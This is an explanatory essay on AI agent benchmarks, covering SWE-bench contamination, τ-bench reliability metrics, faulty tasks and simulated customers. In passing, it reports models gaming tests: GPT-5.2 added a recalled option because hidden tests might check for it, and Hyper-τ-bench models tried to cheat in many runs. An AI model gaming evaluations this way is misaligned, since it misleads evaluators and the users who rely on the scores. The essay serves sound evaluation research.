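SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so models may have seen the fixes in training. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing how models did on tasks from before that year and on newer ones. They found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones when it was given the right files.

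The evidence against later models is much stronger. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of human fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recited the problem and the exact change to Django's rule for valid usernames. (Django is a framework for building websites, and many of the tasks come from it.)

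Such memories can also help a model pass a faulty test. Another Django task requires a new option called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from Django's release notes and added it because hidden tests might check for it.

A model that recalls a solution might have solved the task anyway, so it is harder to establish how much recall raises scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten best Verified submissions by up to 11.8%. The drop exceeded 20% on tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours and was below 10% on shorter ones. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier studies. In one, models named the right file, apparently from memory, up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on outside projects, so much of this apparent recall may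 be good guessing. The other found that the issue or its comments already contained the solution for 33% of successful patches.

Anthropic holds that memorisation doesn't explain its progress. According to *Section 6*, a set of outside notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's gains on SWE-bench remained after Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorised, however strict the filter. This is useful evidence, but a filter can remove only the tasks where it detects memorisation, and half-remembering an option name may be enough to pass a task.

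SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from a separate team, offers another check. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, when comparable models scored over 70% on Verified, but cautions that part of the gap reflects longer and harder tasks. OpenAI also found some leaks from Pro when it questioned models, but they were rarer than those from Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro. Leaks have probably inflated Verified scores by several points, enough to make a comparison between two leading models unreliable, but they can't account for most of the rise since 2023.

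*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a rule for future benchmarks. Each benchmark would have to publish its audits, its checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. Buyers could then see how much of a score depended on doubtful tasks, though the rule wouldn't prevent leaks.

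### Passing the tests and writing acceptable code

A maintainer may reject a patch that passes every test because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or lacks tests of its own. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that passing tests was not enough to show that a model's code was reliable. They noticed that models wrote basic code that made little use of the rest of the project, while human fixes often improved the surrounding structure.

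Newer benchmarks try to measure the difference. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, has 150 tasks that maintainers wrote based on real pull requests. A patch has to pass hidden tests and is also graded on a rubric, which checks, for example, whether it includes the required tests and avoids forbidden methods. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified but only 46.3% on FrontierCode's main set. It met FrontierCode's basic requirements, which are mostly tests, on just 48.8% of the tasks, and the rest of the rubric lowered its score only slightly. Most of the gap between the two benchmarks therefore doesn't come from working code that maintainers would reject.

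*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines tests with conditions that represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Nearly half of its 100 tasks come with extra patches, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, that the grader must classify correctly before the task is used. This check addresses the problem of tests that accept wrong fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that isn't statistically significant. Pigott chose tasks that current models found difficult, so these scores don't isolate the effect of maintainers' standards either.

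### Later versions and successors

The creators have accepted much of the criticism. Members of the team helped make Verified and also produced two versions that go beyond the original Python projects. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds images such as screenshots to the issues. Claude Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on Multilingual and 54.9% on Multimodal.

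John Yang, a joint lead author on both original papers, went further in a December 2025 interview, Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*. Yang disliked relying on tests to judge code and objected that the tasks are independent, so a model never has to face the consequences of its earlier decisions. Yang presented CodeClash as an alternative. Each model maintains its own program over several rounds, editing it before it competes against the other models' programs, for example in a strategy game. The results of these competitions replace tests as the way to judge the code.

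ProgramBench gives an agent a finished program and its documentation but none of the source code, which the agent must rebuild from scratch without internet access. In November 2026, the main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* included ProgramBench, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65%, 47.3% and 65.8% respectively. The table did not include SWE-bench Verified.

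In all of these benchmarks, the agent still works alone once it has its instructions. Yang's interviewer, who worked part-time at Cognition, objected that real users leave things out of their requests and want a quick exchange with the agent. Yang largely agreed, but thought it would be hard to build a simulated user good enough to test this.

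## τ-bench: testing whether an agent succeeds every time

In June 2024, Narasimhan's research team at Sierra released τ-bench (short for tool-agent-user) to test agents in conditions like customer service. In Sierra's announcement, the team criticized SWE-bench and similar benchmarks for supplying all the information at once and measuring only average performance. A real customer explains a problem bit by bit, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while helping. A company that handles millions of conversations also needs the agent to treat the same request the same way each time.

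Sierra sells customer-service agents, so it had a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement reports the poor scores of simple agents, then describes the broader abilities of Sierra's own agents, which have extra models supervising them. It gives no τ-bench scores for Sierra's agents. The scores for other companies' models are easier to trust, because Sierra published the code and data and several outside groups have since run the benchmark and criticised it.

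### One airline task

Yao and colleagues wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one airline task, a language model plays Mia Li, a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, are to be concise and to ask for a cancellation and a new booking if the airline can't change the flight. The agent has a policy document and tools for searching flights and reading and changing reservations.

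The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 p.m. the day before. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking. It is now 3 p.m., 21 hours after the booking. The agent explains that it can't change the flight but can cancel it and book a new one, and asks for permission. The customer agrees, and the agent cancels the flight. It still has to find and book a flight to San Francisco.

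The booking software doesn't enforce the rule about basic economy, so the agent has to apply it. If the agent had called the tool for changing flights, the software would have made the change.

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, which the researchers worked out in advance. The agent can phrase its messages however it likes, but it fails if it makes a wrong booking. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer specific information. In one retail task, the customer wants to know how much each of two options would save, and the agent passes only if its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

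This check depends on each task having only one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running every retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining the tasks it rarely or never solved. The check still misses some violations. An agent that cancels a flight without asking first breaks the policy but passes, because the final database is correct.

### How pass^k works

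For reliability, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, the estimate is:

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

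pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent solves a task in six of eight attempts, both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Both fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Imagine two agents that both succeed 75% of the time on average:

| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
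|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same three tasks in four | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Solves every task three times in four | 75% | over 99.9% | 10% |

The second agent scores nearly perfectly on pass@8, a metric that suits programming, where a developer can run the tests and keep whichever attempt passes. But an airline can't cancel a booking eight times and keep the best result. It would do better with the first agent, because it could identify the tasks that always fail and send them to its staff.

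τ-bench keeps the database and the simulated customer's instructions the same across attempts, but the customer's wording varies, and so does the conversation that follows. A low pass^k therefore means that small differences in the conversation can change whether the customer gets the right result.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on average, but its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If it had always solved the same retail tasks, pass^8 would have been 61%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual result was in between because GPT-4o solved some tasks reliably and many others only some of the time.

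Yao and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4o's failed retail conversations and attributed four of the failures to the task instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered a wrong detail in a tool call. In another 25%, it made the wrong decision, often by missing a rule. For example, the policy allows only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, it completed only part of the request.

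τ-bench also tested GPT-4o without the policy document. Its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. The retail tasks were therefore a weak test of rule-following, since GPT-4o could do nearly as well with common sense alone.

By 2025 the best models were solving more than 80% of the retail tasks, according to Sierra. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report the latest scores in *J-tau*. They tested newer models on a revised version of the benchmark while preparing a Japanese edition. With their corrected scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87.3% of the airline tasks and 81.3% of the retail tasks. Qwen3.5-397B, a model with downloadable weights, solved 86.7% and 88.9%. These are averages over three attempts, so they give little information about reliability. The tasks have also changed since 2024, and part of the rise may come from repairs to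 the benchmark.

### Faulty tasks and a scoring error

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page for the other 26 tasks, describes the faults. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous or referred to dates that had already passed.

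The faults made agents look much worse than they were. The best score in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* is 58.8% on the full set, while the best on the 26 tasks without faults is 83.1%. GPT-4o's airline score from 2024 is probably too low for the same reason.

Sierra corrected many of these tasks in March 2026, when it released a new version called τ³-bench. The corrections removed wrong answers and ambiguities from the airline, retail and newer telecom tasks. Sierra credits outside audits for many of the fixes, especially one by Amazon, and says that Anthropic contributed several more.

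In October 2026, Yano and colleagues reported that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so an agent could pass only by guessing the card in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair but only 27.8% of the six that did. More of its airline failures therefore came from the six faulty tasks than from all the others, and the airline set can now show little difference between the best models. In retail, most of its failures were on sound tasks.

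Yano and colleagues also found a mistake in how the benchmark adds up scores. When a model returns an empty message or a badly formed tool call, the benchmark's software treats this as a technical fault and tries again up to three times. If the problem persists, it leaves that attempt out of the average. But these are usually the model's own errors, so a model that often breaks down gets credit only for the conversations it manages to finish. Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures instead:

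| Model | Airline, original scoring | Airline, corrected | Retail, original scoring | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 | 74.0 | 86.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 | 85.3 | 50.9 |

Under the original scoring, the tiny Qwen3.5-4B beat every other model in the comparison on the airline tasks, even though half of its attempts ended in an empty message. The correction barely changes the scores of strong models, which rarely make such errors. It matters most to anyone choosing a small, cheap model based on its τ-bench score.

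### Simulated and real customers

The benchmark also depends on a language model simulating a customer realistically. To check this, Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of simulating the customer, and attributed only 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. This suggests that outright mistakes by the simulated customer cause few failures, but a simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

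Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 original tasks, with three people on each task. They compared these people with 31 simulated users and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than people, and the agent's success rate reached 77.8% with some of them.

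The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent got something wrong. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to act more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

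They also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. A τ-bench score is therefore a poor guide to customer satisfaction. This doesn't show that the database check is wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

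The other study, *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers first ran tasks five times with a simulated customer, then chose three at each success rate from 0% to 100%. On tasks the agent had never solved in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time.

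The design partly explains the first gap. An agent can fail a task five times in a row even when its true success rate on that task is well above zero, so some improvement was likely with any customer. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way.

The agent also served some groups worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant. A benchmark that simulates only one kind of customer can't detect such gaps.

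Across all the retail tasks, GPT-4o's score as an agent ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and blamed the customer for 40% of them, far more than Yao and colleagues had. The two teams studied different tasks and may have assigned blame differently, but the original estimate now looks optimistic.

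Both studies paid most or all of their participants to play a part, and someone following a script may misread it and make mistakes that a real customer would not. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the human customer for 62% of the failures they examined. The results are good evidence that simulated customers differ from people, but weaker evidence of how an agent would do with real customers.

### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

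Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that doesn't include Narasimhan, have measured reliability more broadly. They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Besides running every task five times, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

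Their measure of consistency differs from pass^k. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The group deliberately let an agent that always fails score perfectly on consistency, to separate reliability from capability, whereas pass^k combines the two.

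They concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents usually coped when a tool failed, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models estimated their own chances of success better on average, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. On τ-bench, the newest models violated policy less often but still occasionally committed serious violations. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

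The detailed scores are somewhat more encouraging than that conclusion. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But part of the reliability score had little room to rise, because most models already did well when tools failed or data changed format. On consistency alone, the four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, and the other 11 between 0.55 and 0.80. With five attempts per task, a score of 0.81 means at least about 70% of tasks had the same result every time.

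Earlier versions of these results understate how consistent the agents were. The group's first formula scored a task zero unless all five attempts had the same outcome. Four readers pointed out the error, and Princeton has since corrected it.

The best agents have therefore become more dependable as well as more capable, at least on these tasks. They are still some way from being dependable enough for an airline to leave unsupervised. The evidence from τ-bench is also thin, because it comes from 26 tasks, one scaffold and simulated customers.

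### Later versions

In the original benchmark, only the agent can act on the database. τ²-bench, which Barres, Narasimhan and colleagues released in 2025, gives the customer tools too. Its telecoms tasks resemble a call to technical support, in which the agent can check an account but the customer has to restart the phone or change a setting. In Sierra's tests, success rates were up to 25 points lower when agents had to talk the customer through some of the steps than when they controlled everything, even for strong models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Some models have since come close to solving all of these tasks, including Qwen3.5-397B, which solved 98.5% in the tests by Yano and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85.1%.

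τ³-bench added two harder tests in 2026. In τ-Knowledge, the agent has to find a bank's rules among 698 documents, and the best model at its release, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks. τ-Voice moves the conversation to a noisy phone line, where voice agents solved 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply.

Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, released in September 2026, asks a model to build a customer-service agent instead of acting as one. The model receives a simulated company's records and can question a simulated client. Sierra then tests the finished agent on tasks the model hasn't seen. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of these tests. When an engineer who knew the business well worked with a model of the same class, the pass rate was 82.2%.

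Much of that gap seems to come from missing information. On some tasks, only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, but the models asked at most four questions. In the banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. The engineer started with much of this knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill at building agents. One sentence of design advice raised one model's telecoms score from 31% to 67%, which suggests that poor design was also a problem. Sierra also reports that the models tried to cheat at least once in 17% to 42% of runs, and that no attempt succeeded.
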